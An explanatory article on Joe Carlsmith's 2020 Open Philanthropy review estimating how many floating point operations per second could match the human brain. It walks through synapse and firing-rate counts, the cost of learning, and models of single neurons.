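# Open Philanthropy's 2020 review of the computing power needed to match the human brain

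## What the review asked and what a reader needs to know first

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second (a million billion) are enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software. He saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 operations per second, a million times as many, are needed.

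The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published the review in September 2020; Coefficient Giving (2025) is the same organisation, renamed in November 2025. Its grants include funding for work on the risks of advanced AI, and how urgent that work is depends on when such AI is likely to arrive. In 2019 it was setting up a team called Worldview Investigations to write down and examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith later recalled an early summary of the hypotheses the team was to investigate: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The review came under "AI soon", a subject known in the field as AI timelines.

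### From running costs to timelines

Forecasters had used the brain as a benchmark for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both projected when available computing power would match the brain's. The basic objection is that a computer as powerful as a brain also needs the right software to do what a brain does. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and made further arguments about software.

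Machine learning illustrates the objection, since hardware that can run an AI system may fall far short of the hardware needed to create it. Engineers create a modern AI system by training it, which means running it repeatedly on data and adjusting it as they go. ResNet-152, a network that recognises images, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games of Go in training.

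If training consists largely of running the system, a forecaster can estimate the computing power needed for training from the amount needed for one run and an assumed number of runs. That estimate also covers part of the work of creating the software, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was building a forecast of this kind and needed figures for the brain.

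Carlsmith left her the question of how much computing power training would take. He also warned that AI as capable as the brain might not be close even if his best guesses were right. Machines in the range he found plausible already existed in 2020. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, could do around 10^14 operations per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4×10^17.

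### Who did the work

Carlsmith is a philosopher with a doctorate from Oxford and a first degree from Yale, both in philosophy, according to his Open Philanthropy staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*. He said in the review that he was not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. The project grew out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed, for instance, that one addition might be enough to represent what happens when a signal reaches a connection between two brain cells. The project soon went well beyond those arguments, and Carlsmith asked readers not to attribute his conclusions to Amodei.

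Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. The acknowledgements name 25 outside people in neuroscience and eight in other fields, and Open Philanthropy published notes from many of the conversations online with the interviewees' approval. Among these notes, *Professor Rosa Cao, Assistant Professor of Philosophy* (2019) covers computational models of the brain's biophysics, and *Dr. Paul Christiano, Researcher, OpenAI* (2020) covers communication within the brain and the physics of erasing information. The team was deliberately open because, according to Carlsmith, it wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the reasoning and point out where it went wrong, even if they did not trust its staff or advisors.

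The interviews matter to the result because Carlsmith gave weight to experts' intuitions and speculations, and to some factual claims he had not checked. He did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. He interviewed people who worked on something relevant, were willing to talk, or were recommended by another interviewee, and he thought such filters plausibly favoured those sympathetic to low figures. A neuroscientist who considers the question hopeless, for instance, has little reason to agree to an interview. A remark in the review that "various experts" found a number reasonable is therefore some evidence for that number, but not a measure of opinion across the field.

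### Floating point operations

A computer stores a floating point number in a form like scientific notation, as significant digits multiplied by a power of a fixed base. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating point operation, or FLOP. A machine's FLOP/s is the number of these operations it does each second. Carlsmith chose this measure mainly because Cotra's forecast took FLOP/s as an input.

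Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store data in memory and move it to the processor in time, or the processor sits idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. As Carlsmith understood it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

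He dealt with this by basing every figure in the review on an idealised computer, with enough memory and bandwidth to keep all its arithmetic units busy, but not an absurd amount. With unlimited memory, a computer could store the right response to every possible input in a giant table and do almost no arithmetic. Because of this idealisation, a FLOP/s figure alone isn't enough to conclude that a particular machine could do the brain's work, since the machine might be fast enough at arithmetic but have too little memory.

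Carlsmith assumed only that a conventional, non-quantum computer could get the same results as the brain with enough floating point arithmetic, even if the brain itself does no such arithmetic. Some writers reject this assumption, including the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Carlsmith noted the dispute but did not argue it.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 10^11 neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals, and a similar number of other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branching fibres called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon branches at its end and meets other neurons, usually at their dendrites, at junctions called synapses. Estimates of the average number of synapses per neuron mostly range from 1,000 to 10,000, or 10^14 to 10^15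 synapses in the whole brain. This tenfold range carries through to every estimate that starts from the number of synapses.

Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, which opens channels and raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. The synaptic weight is the expected size of this voltage change. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, which is part of how the brain learns.

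Carlsmith called the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse" and used it as the unit for most of his counting. Brains also pass signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse widely and direct electrical junctions between cells, and it is unclear how much these would add to the computing power needed.

The anatomy is mostly settled, but how all this activity adds up to solving a problem or recognising a face is not. Carlsmith described the limits of current understanding as one of the clearest lessons from his interviews. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. More tools alone may not solve the problem. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied analogues of standard neuroscientific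 methods to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate as much as they liked. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

Because scientists understand the brain incompletely, conclusions depend heavily on where one puts the burden of proof. Some of the experts started from simple models that have had some success and asked for a strong reason to add detail. Others started from the full biological complexity of the cell and asked for a strong reason to believe that a given simplification loses nothing that matters. Both demands are hard to meet. Carlsmith separated the question of how scientists should do neuroscience from the question of how to bet now on what they will eventually conclude, and he addressed the second.

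### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith defined a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. He gave three examples: reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour; reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's; and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. He then asked to what extent the brain provides evidence, for some number F, that a computer with F FLOP/s could do any task the human brain can.

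F has to be enough for each task separately, not for one system that is both the best physicist and the best tennis player. As a stand-in for F, Carlsmith often used the FLOP/s needed to run a task-functional model, a computational model that replicates what a generic human brain can do. Real brains vary, by as much as a factor of two in size, but these differences are small compared with the estimates' range of several factors of ten. The question excludes consciousness, moral status and personal identity, insofar as they involve anything beyond inputs and outputs. It also excludes the body, so if a task needs hands or eyes, only the brain's share of the work counts.

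"Given the right software" is a major condition. A figure for F could be correct even if nobody ever found that software.

Carlsmith used the analogy of a bridge to explain what kind of answer to expect. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. The river already has one bridge. If it is brick, they can count the bricks, and if it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks could do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough. But the true minimum may be far lower, because studying one bridge does not show how few bricks a very clever engineer would need.

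A sound estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computing power that is enough to match it, but little indication of how much of that amount is unnecessary. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. In that case, the sufficient amount would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

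People often ask instead how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to. Like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, this has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. They might mean the fewest FLOP/s needed to do the tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with a program that human engineers could actually find. The second meaning sounds the most natural, but "brain-like" is hard to define. A program might copy the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres but work far more efficiently within each, and it is unclear whether that counts as brain-like. Requiring fidelity down to the smallest parts makes the estimate too high. By that rule, matching a V100 chip would mean simulating its transistors, which would take far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s the chip actually performs. Carlsmith found no version of "equivalent" that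 satisfied him and kept to the looser question of how many FLOP/s would be enough.

### Four methods, and the estimates before them

The review approaches that question in four ways. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's biological mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the machine's computing power up to the whole brain. The limit method combines the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, with the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information, to get an upper bound. The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information passes between parts of the brain.

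The mechanistic method fills the most pages, and Carlsmith (2020) wrote in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that it also got the most weight. He had not vetted the communication estimates at all. He described all the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations to "be held lightly".

Since 1989, authors had been estimating the brain's computation by multiplying the number of synapses by an average firing rate and by some unit of computation per spike. Their totals ran from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Robert Freitas produced the low figure in 1996, assuming 10^13 synapses active 10 times a second, and Nick Bostrom produced the high one in 1998, assuming 5×10^14 synapses active 100 times a second. Carlsmith attributed the spread mainly to such differences in synapse count and firing rate, although in this pair the unit matters nearly as much, since Freitas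 counted 64-bit words and Bostrom counted single bits. Because the totals all come from one method, their rough agreement is only weak evidence that the method is right. These authors had mostly not defended their assumptions, above all the firing rate and the amount of computation to assign to each spike through a synapse. Carlsmith thought many of them had set the firing rate too high.

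## Counting operations at the synapses

Carlsmith kept the form of the older estimates but argued for each input. He first multiplied the number of synapses, 10^14 to 10^15, by the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second, 0.1 to 1. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He then multiplied this by the FLOPs it takes to represent one such event, for which he allowed 1 to 100, and got 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

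The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom. The synapse count accounts for a factor of 10, the firing rate for another 10, and the number of operations per synaptic event for the remaining 100.

### How often a synapse receives a spike

Synapses are hard to count because they are 200 to 500 billionths of a metre across, visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay shortly after death. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the human brain has 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 of them, which is in the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

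Carlsmith differed most from his predecessors on the firing rate. In slices of human cortex, one class of cells averaged up to 338 spikes per second. But neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second, and the experts he consulted tended to assume averages of 1 to 10.

He gave most weight to an argument from energy. Spikes use a lot of energy because the cell has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane after each one, and the brain's energy supply is limited. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin had worked out an energy budget for rat neurons. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled it up for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Human cortical neurons are larger than a rat's and make more synapses, but are not otherwise known to differ in basic structure.

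Lennie's figures can be used to roughly reconstruct the average firing rate of neurons in the cortex. The cortex uses about 3.4×10^21 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per minute, or 5.7×10^19 per second. About 13% of this goes to pumping sodium and potassium back after spikes, and each spike takes about 2.4×10^9 molecules. The cortex therefore produces about 3×10^9 spikes per second. Divided among some 20 billion neurons, that is about 0.15 spikes per second each, close to Lennie's published average of 0.16.

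Lennie also repeated the calculation with every parameter set to underestimate the energy a spike uses, and still got only 0.94 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. The research group AI Impacts, in *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), concluded that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

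This argument also has weak points. It depends on scaling a rat's energy budget to a human, and it covers only the cortex, which has less than a quarter of the brain's neurons, while Carlsmith applied the rate to the whole brain. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The most common type of cell there has comparatively few synapses, so a different firing rate in the cerebellum would affect the count of spikes through synapses less than its number of cells suggests.

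Direct recordings often give higher rates, probably because experimenters who find neurons by listening for their spikes tend to miss those that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts the resulting bias at about a factor of ten and suggests scaling many published rates down by that much. Its best guess was an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith thought this reasonable and narrowed it to 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie had treated 0.94 as an overestimate.

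In older estimates, Ralph Merkle and Carver Mead assumed about 10 spikes per second, and Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second for each connection. Explanations for why they and Bostrom chose such high rates are partly guesswork. An author who relied on recordings biased towards active cells would get something like 10, and one who mistook a cell's maximum rate for its average would get 100 or more. Informal websites still give figures from below 1 to 200, without references.

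Carlsmith did not rule out 10 spikes per second, the figure Kording had suggested to him, but he strongly doubted 100. If the rate were 10, Lennie's estimate would be too low by one to two orders of magnitude, and the top of the range would rise from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The total is proportional to both the synapse count and the firing rate, so a better measurement that changed either one threefold would also change the total threefold, which is small compared with the 10,000-fold range.

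### What one spike costs

Amodei had suggested the argument for counting a single FLOP. If we leave learning aside, a program can represent a spike's effect in one operation, by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's current voltage.

Some authors also count a multiplication, since artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight before adding up the results. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so the weight is only ever multiplied by one or zero, and a program can skip that step. The inputs in an artificial network resemble firing rates more than single spikes. Multiplying a rate by the weight and adding the result takes two FLOPs, but it takes several spikes to convey one rate, so on this analogy each spike accounts for less than two FLOPs.

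The number of bits needed to represent a synapse's strength depends on how many different strengths it can have. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Their criterion came from signal detection theory, in which an ideal observer can tell whether a signal is above or below a threshold 69% of the time when signal and noise are equal. Other estimates are mostly lower. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested "a few" bits, and Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli cited experiments in which some synapses had as few as two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. Christof Koch suggested between 6 and 7 bits for the neuron's voltage.

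A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, and a half-precision one uses 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough, so the operations in his count are smaller than those computer makers usually advertise. Revised measurements of bits per synapse would hardly affect the range, because representing finer differences in synaptic strength takes longer numbers rather than more additions. A 32-bit number already has more than four times as many bits as Koch's estimate requires.

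Real synapses are more complicated than one addition, partly because they are unreliable. A spike releases a packet of neurotransmitter only with some probability, which can be below 0.1 at one synapse and above 0.9 at another. Carlsmith doubted that this adds much to the operation count. The randomness follows a simple distribution, and Christiano thought a program could sample from an approximation of it with little computation. The brain can also make a synapse reliable by giving it more release sites, so the unreliability may be mostly a way of saving resources. However, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in computationally complex ways.

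Modelling the timing of a synapse's response takes more computation. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving neuron take time to open and close, so the synaptic conductance, which is how easily charge flows at a given moment, rises and then falls. Treating the spike as one instantaneous jump in voltage leaves out this rise and fall. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs electronics modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for it in the 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, describing it as a filter response lasting 20 milliseconds. He added at least one FLOP for multiplying by the weight and at least 10 for learning, and rounded the total to at least 50.

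Sarpeshkar's lower bound for the whole brain was 6×10^16 FLOP/s, based on 2.4×10^14 synapses, 5 spikes per second and 50 FLOPs per spike at each synapse. Carlsmith was not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind for the 50 FLOPs. Two operations in each of 20 one-millisecond steps would give 40, but this derivation is only a guess. Most of the gap between Sarpeshkar's bound and the low estimates comes from the firing rate. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 2×10^15 FLOP/s.

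Open Philanthropy also discussed the 40 FLOPs with Adam Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who advised on the project. According to *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he agreed that the shape of the response matters, because a model that doesn't properly add up spikes arriving close together will give the wrong output. But he doubted that a model needs the exact shape or has to recompute it for every spike, and he expected that a modeller could simplify the calculation or leave it out.

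Marblestone's own reason for going above one FLOP was that the effect of a spike might depend on which neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of cells) are present, on recent spikes at the same synapse, on the concentrations of various ions, and on which receptors and channels are active. A synapse could then be a finite state machine with perhaps dozens of states, meaning that its response to an input depends on which state it is in. He was fairly comfortable with 1 FLOP as a low estimate and about 100 as a high one, and his best guess was 10 to 100. He would have found thousands very strange, partly because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random.

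Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for possible omissions. It is a round allowance rather than a measurement, and two experts' figures happen to fall within it.

### The assumption that idle synapses cost nothing

All of these figures count operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith called this the "sparse FLOPs assumption", and it lowers the estimate more than any other choice. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short timesteps, often of one millisecond, and update every variable at each step whether or not anything has happened.

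A synapse that receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second receives no spike in at least 999 of every 1,000 one-millisecond time steps. Updating all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at every step takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, this requires at least 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the top of the range obtained by counting operations only when a spike arrives.

| What the model charges for | Events or updates per second | FLOP/s at 1 FLOP each | FLOP/s at 100 FLOPs each |
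|---|---|---|---|
| Each spike through a synapse | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Each synapse, every millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Each synapse, every tenth of a millisecond | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^20 to 10^21 |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used timesteps in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram has used them too. But Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) ran a large cortical simulation that updated neurons at every timestep and synapses only when a spike reached them, so event-based counting corresponds to a kind of program that people have written.

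Counting operations only when a spike arrives could miss computation that happens in a synapse between spikes. If the weight stays the same, there is nothing to compute. If some quantity merely fades at a known rate, a program can wait for the next spike and calculate the decay from the elapsed time. Event-based counting fails if variables in the synapse keep interacting in ways that cannot be calculated with such a shortcut. Carlsmith assumed the method was adequate, but only for simple models in which the weight does not change between spikes. He acknowledged that the budget could rise by a few orders of magnitude if this assumption is wrong.

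Current hardware often wastes the potential saving by multiplying by zeros. In deep learning, between half and nearly all of the numbers a chip multiplies may be zeros, according to Cerebras, which designs its chips to skip them. Carlsmith regarded this waste as an engineering problem with little bearing on what the brain's tasks require. But it makes the estimate harder to apply to a particular machine, because a chip that multiplies by every zero will need far more FLOP/s than estimated.

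### Adding the cost of learning

The count so far treats synaptic weights as fixed. In a living brain they change, and some changes last a few hundred milliseconds while others last much longer. Neurons also change their own electrical properties, and synapses form and disappear. An estimate meant to cover every task the brain can perform has to include these changes, because learning something new is one of those tasks. Many other tasks, such as tying a shoelace once a person knows how, involve hardly any learning.

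Researchers have not agreed on a model of how the brain learns. Carlsmith collected several candidates and estimated how much computation each would require, relying mainly on what experts told him.

The simplest learning rules are Hebbian rules, under which a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, sometimes together with a reward signal. In one version that Marblestone described, a synapse gets stronger if both neurons were active and there was dopamine in roughly the last three seconds. Such a rule takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, uses a variant, and Zador expected the general outline to be right.

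Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent. After the network produces an output, the algorithm works backwards through it to find how a small change in each weight would have affected the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so learning roughly doubles the computation needed for a network with fixed weights. Three of the experts, Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured estimates in this region. Pearlmutter's best guess was a factor of two. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* also mentions work by one of his postdoctoral researchers on automatic differentiation, a technique for computing such gradients, with an overhead of at worst a factor of six. Researchers have long disputed whether the brain does anything like gradient descent.

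In a simple model of a synapse, new memories overwrite old ones if the weights change easily, and the network can't learn if they change with difficulty. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi (2016) proposed a model to address this problem. Each synapse contains several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so a recent change can take hold without immediately erasing an older one. Carlsmith estimated, with great uncertainty, that this model requires 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with a single number. An experiment by Christos Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) gives the lower figure some support. They added 30 such variables to each synapse of an artificial learning system, and its running time rose by only a factor of 1.5 to 2. The addition also reduced catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of artificial networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

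Second-order methods would exceed the compute budget. They use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and curvature depends on how pairs of weights interact. With 10^14 synapses, there are about 10^28 ordered pairs. Practical versions use approximations, but the computation per learning step still grows much faster than the network. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses such methods, and Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could. Perturbation methods, which make random changes to a network and keep the ones that earn a reward, need less computation per step than gradient descent but learn slowly. Richards thought people learn from less data than these methods would require.

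Carlsmith had two further reasons to expect learning to require only modest computation. One is that much of the biology is slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses turned over in two weeks, that would be about 4×10^7 events per second. At 0.1 spikes per second each, the same synapses would handle 10^14 spikes per second, so each gained or lost synapse could require two million FLOPs before the total matched one FLOP per spike. Many of the chemical signals involved in learning also take seconds or longer. Some lasting changes depend on gene transcription, which is considered rapid if it happens within minutes.

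A slow change can be the result of fast calculation, which is a problem for this argument. In some learning rules, a synapse updates a hidden marker at each spike, but the marker alters the weight only if a reward follows later, so the weight seldom changes. One well-known form of learning at synapses depends on which of two neurons fires first, to within a few milliseconds. Marblestone made the same distinction between slow changes and fast calculation. In Open Philanthropy's account of his views, complicated influences on a synapse increase the computing power needed mainly if something has to be calculated at about the rate of spikes.

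The other reason comes from Lennie's energy budget, which is also the source of the firing rate. In that budget, 28% of the cortex's energy maintains the resting voltage of neurons and another 26% goes to spikes and their after-effects, leaving less than half for everything else, including learning. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, learning should less than double the total computation. That assumption is very uncertain, because a chemical reaction that uses almost no energy in a cell may take a lot of computation to simulate in detail.

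On this evidence, Carlsmith allowed from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs for learning each time a spike passes through a synapse. One to 10 would cover the Hebbian rules, and also gradient descent if the synapses themselves need few FLOPs. One hundred would more than cover the higher guess for Benna and Fusi's model. Since he had already allowed the same range for transmitting spikes, adding learning at most doubles the total, a difference that disappears in rounding to the nearest power of ten. He counted firing decisions separately.

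Carlsmith considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Several of the candidate estimates for learning are multiples of another estimate, so they carry over any error in it. If learning requires X FLOPs at every synapse in every millisecond, the total is X times 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, however simple the learning rule. Some experts were open to much higher figures than his. He argued that not knowing how the brain learns makes a large compute requirement possible but is no positive reason to expect one.

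### Kording's ion channels

Kording questioned whether the estimate should be based on the number of synapses. Ion channels, the proteins that let charge through a neuron's membrane, far outnumber synapses, and he suggested that the brain may be adjusting them too. Carlsmith took this argument from Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, in which Kording presented it as non-standard.

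The argument is that to change a synapse in a helpful direction, the brain needs some way to work out what that synapse contributed to the neuron's behaviour. Ion channels also affect whether a neuron fires, so if the brain can work out a synapse's contribution, it might do the same for a channel. A system under pressure to learn well would benefit from using both.

Kording also favoured gradient descent as a guide to how much computation learning requires, so he and Pearlmutter could agree that learning roughly doubles the total and still reach very different estimates. Doubling one addition per spike gives a figure near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but doubling the computation in a model that tracks every ion channel could give one well above the top.

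Carlsmith accepted that this would lead to higher numbers but did not calculate them, and there was little data to use. Current techniques are very bad at measuring how ion channels change with experience, and Kording thought neuroscientists tend not to study the question for that reason. The lack of evidence for learning in ion channels is therefore only weak evidence against it. Synapses may dominate theories of learning partly because experimenters can measure them.

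## Modelling what a single neuron does

Modelling firing decisions, in which a neuron turns its inputs into spiking or not spiking, may take about as much computing power as modelling synapses. Pearlmutter expected it to take a negligible amount by comparison, as synapses outnumber neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 to one. But the synaptic estimate covers only the moments when a spike arrives, whereas a neuron's voltage changes all the time, and many programs recalculate it at every timestep to check whether it has reached the threshold. With timesteps of one millisecond, 10^11 neurons need 10^14 updates per second, in the middle of the range of 10^13 to 10^15 for spikes through synapses.

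The total then depends on how many operations one update takes. This could be one or billions, depending on how much of the cell's biology the model includes.

### Five models of a neuron

The model on Carlsmith's list that needs the least computation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which many artificial neural networks use. It returns the sum of a cell's inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Its output resembles a firing rate more than individual spikes, so a timestep of 10 milliseconds may be short enough. At one FLOP per step, 10^11 such units take 10^13 FLOP/s. The estimate for synapses already includes the additions that produce the sum.

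Spiking models track a neuron's voltage. In an integrate-and-fire model, inputs raise or lower the voltage, and when it reaches a threshold, the cell spikes and the voltage resets. Simulating this takes as little as 5 FLOPs per millisecond. Izhikevich objected that the simple version of this model cannot reproduce even basic behaviour of cortical cells, such as firing that slows down under a steady input. His own model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery and reproduces many more firing patterns, at 13 FLOPs per millisecond.

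The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the channels that cause the spike. Sodium and potassium channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage, and the current through them changes the voltage. A program has to solve the equations for the channels and the voltage together, using 120 FLOPs for each step of about a tenth of a millisecond. The single-compartment version ignores the cell's shape and uses one voltage for the whole cell.

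The two models that need the most computation include the dendrites. A detailed biophysical model divides the branching dendrites into many short compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and solves thousands of coupled equations. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained an artificial network to reproduce the output of one such model with less computation.

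| Model | Timestep | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, single compartment | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 1 ms | 2×10^7 | 2×10^21 |
| Detailed biophysical model | uncertain | perhaps 10^10 | perhaps 10^24 |

The last figure is very rough. An earlier version of the preprint reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical model, so Carlsmith multiplied the network's computing requirement by roughly 1,000. He also took the figures for the two middle spiking models from Izhikevich without checking them. 10^24 is not an upper limit, because a modeller can always add more detail.

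The totals also assume a new calculation at every timestep. Christiano thought a program could instead collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate which spikes they would have produced. Sarpeshkar counted computation only when a neuron fires, using 1,200 FLOPs per spike, which is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At one spike per second, that lowers the Hodgkin-Huxley total from 10^17 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

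Finer timesteps raise the estimate. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods of solving the equations, some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only if the steps are very small. Carlsmith's example was a thousandth of a millisecond, which would bring even the 5-FLOP model to 5×10^17 FLOP/s. But Eliasmith's simulations, which recognise numbers and predict sequences of them, typically use steps of one millisecond.

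### A seven-layer network for one cell

The gap of more than 10,000-fold between the Hodgkin-Huxley model and the network comes mostly from dendrites. A "point neuron" has no dendrites, so every input goes straight to the cell body. In a real cell, nearby inputs affect one another, and channels in the dendrites can produce local spikes. This processing is called dendritic computation. Moore and colleagues recorded dendritic spikes in living animals at 5 to 10 times the rate of spikes at the cell body. Carlsmith thought that such high rates, if correct, would mean dendritic spikes are important for something, because spikes use scarce energy.

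To measure how complicated a neuron is, Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a cell, recorded which input spikes led to which output, and looked for an artificial network that could learn the relationship. They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict its spikes to the millisecond.

They then used a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, a large neuron with one set of branches near the cell body and another far above it. The model has 12 types of ion channel. They fed it random patterns of excitatory and inhibitory spikes across the dendritic tree.

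Ordinary fully connected networks failed to fit this cell. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. This type of network applies the same learned filters to each successive window of time. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it rated the one with the spike as more likely to contain a spike about 99% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

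Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They pass much more current if the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing. They also stay active for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents and left only faster, voltage-independent excitation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913. The single hidden unit that had matched the integrate-and-fire neuron still failed, so other mechanisms add some complexity too.

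Carlsmith calculated the computing power that the seven-layer network needs from its dimensions. Each of the 128 channels in the first layer combines 1,278 inputs at 35 points in time, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications and as many additions. Each channel in the other six layers combines 128 inputs in the same way, so those layers together take another 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million, of each. The total is about 10 million multiply-and-add pairs, or 2×10^7 FLOPs, per millisecond. That is 2×10^10 FLOP/s per cell and 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 cells. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev told him the calculation looked about right.

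Counting operations only when spikes arrive would not help much here. A program could skip most of the first layer's inputs because they are zeros, but that layer accounts for only about 60% of the operations.

The total depends on which neurons need such a network. Layer 5 pyramidal cells are among the largest in the cortex, while most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar cells with few synapses, which may not need one. If only the cortex's 20 billion neurons each needed a network, the total would be 4×10^20 FLOP/s.

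*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version later published in the journal *Neuron*, changed the required depth to a range of five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). The network also made good predictions for inputs far outside its training data, which makes it less likely that it had merely memorised a narrow set of patterns.

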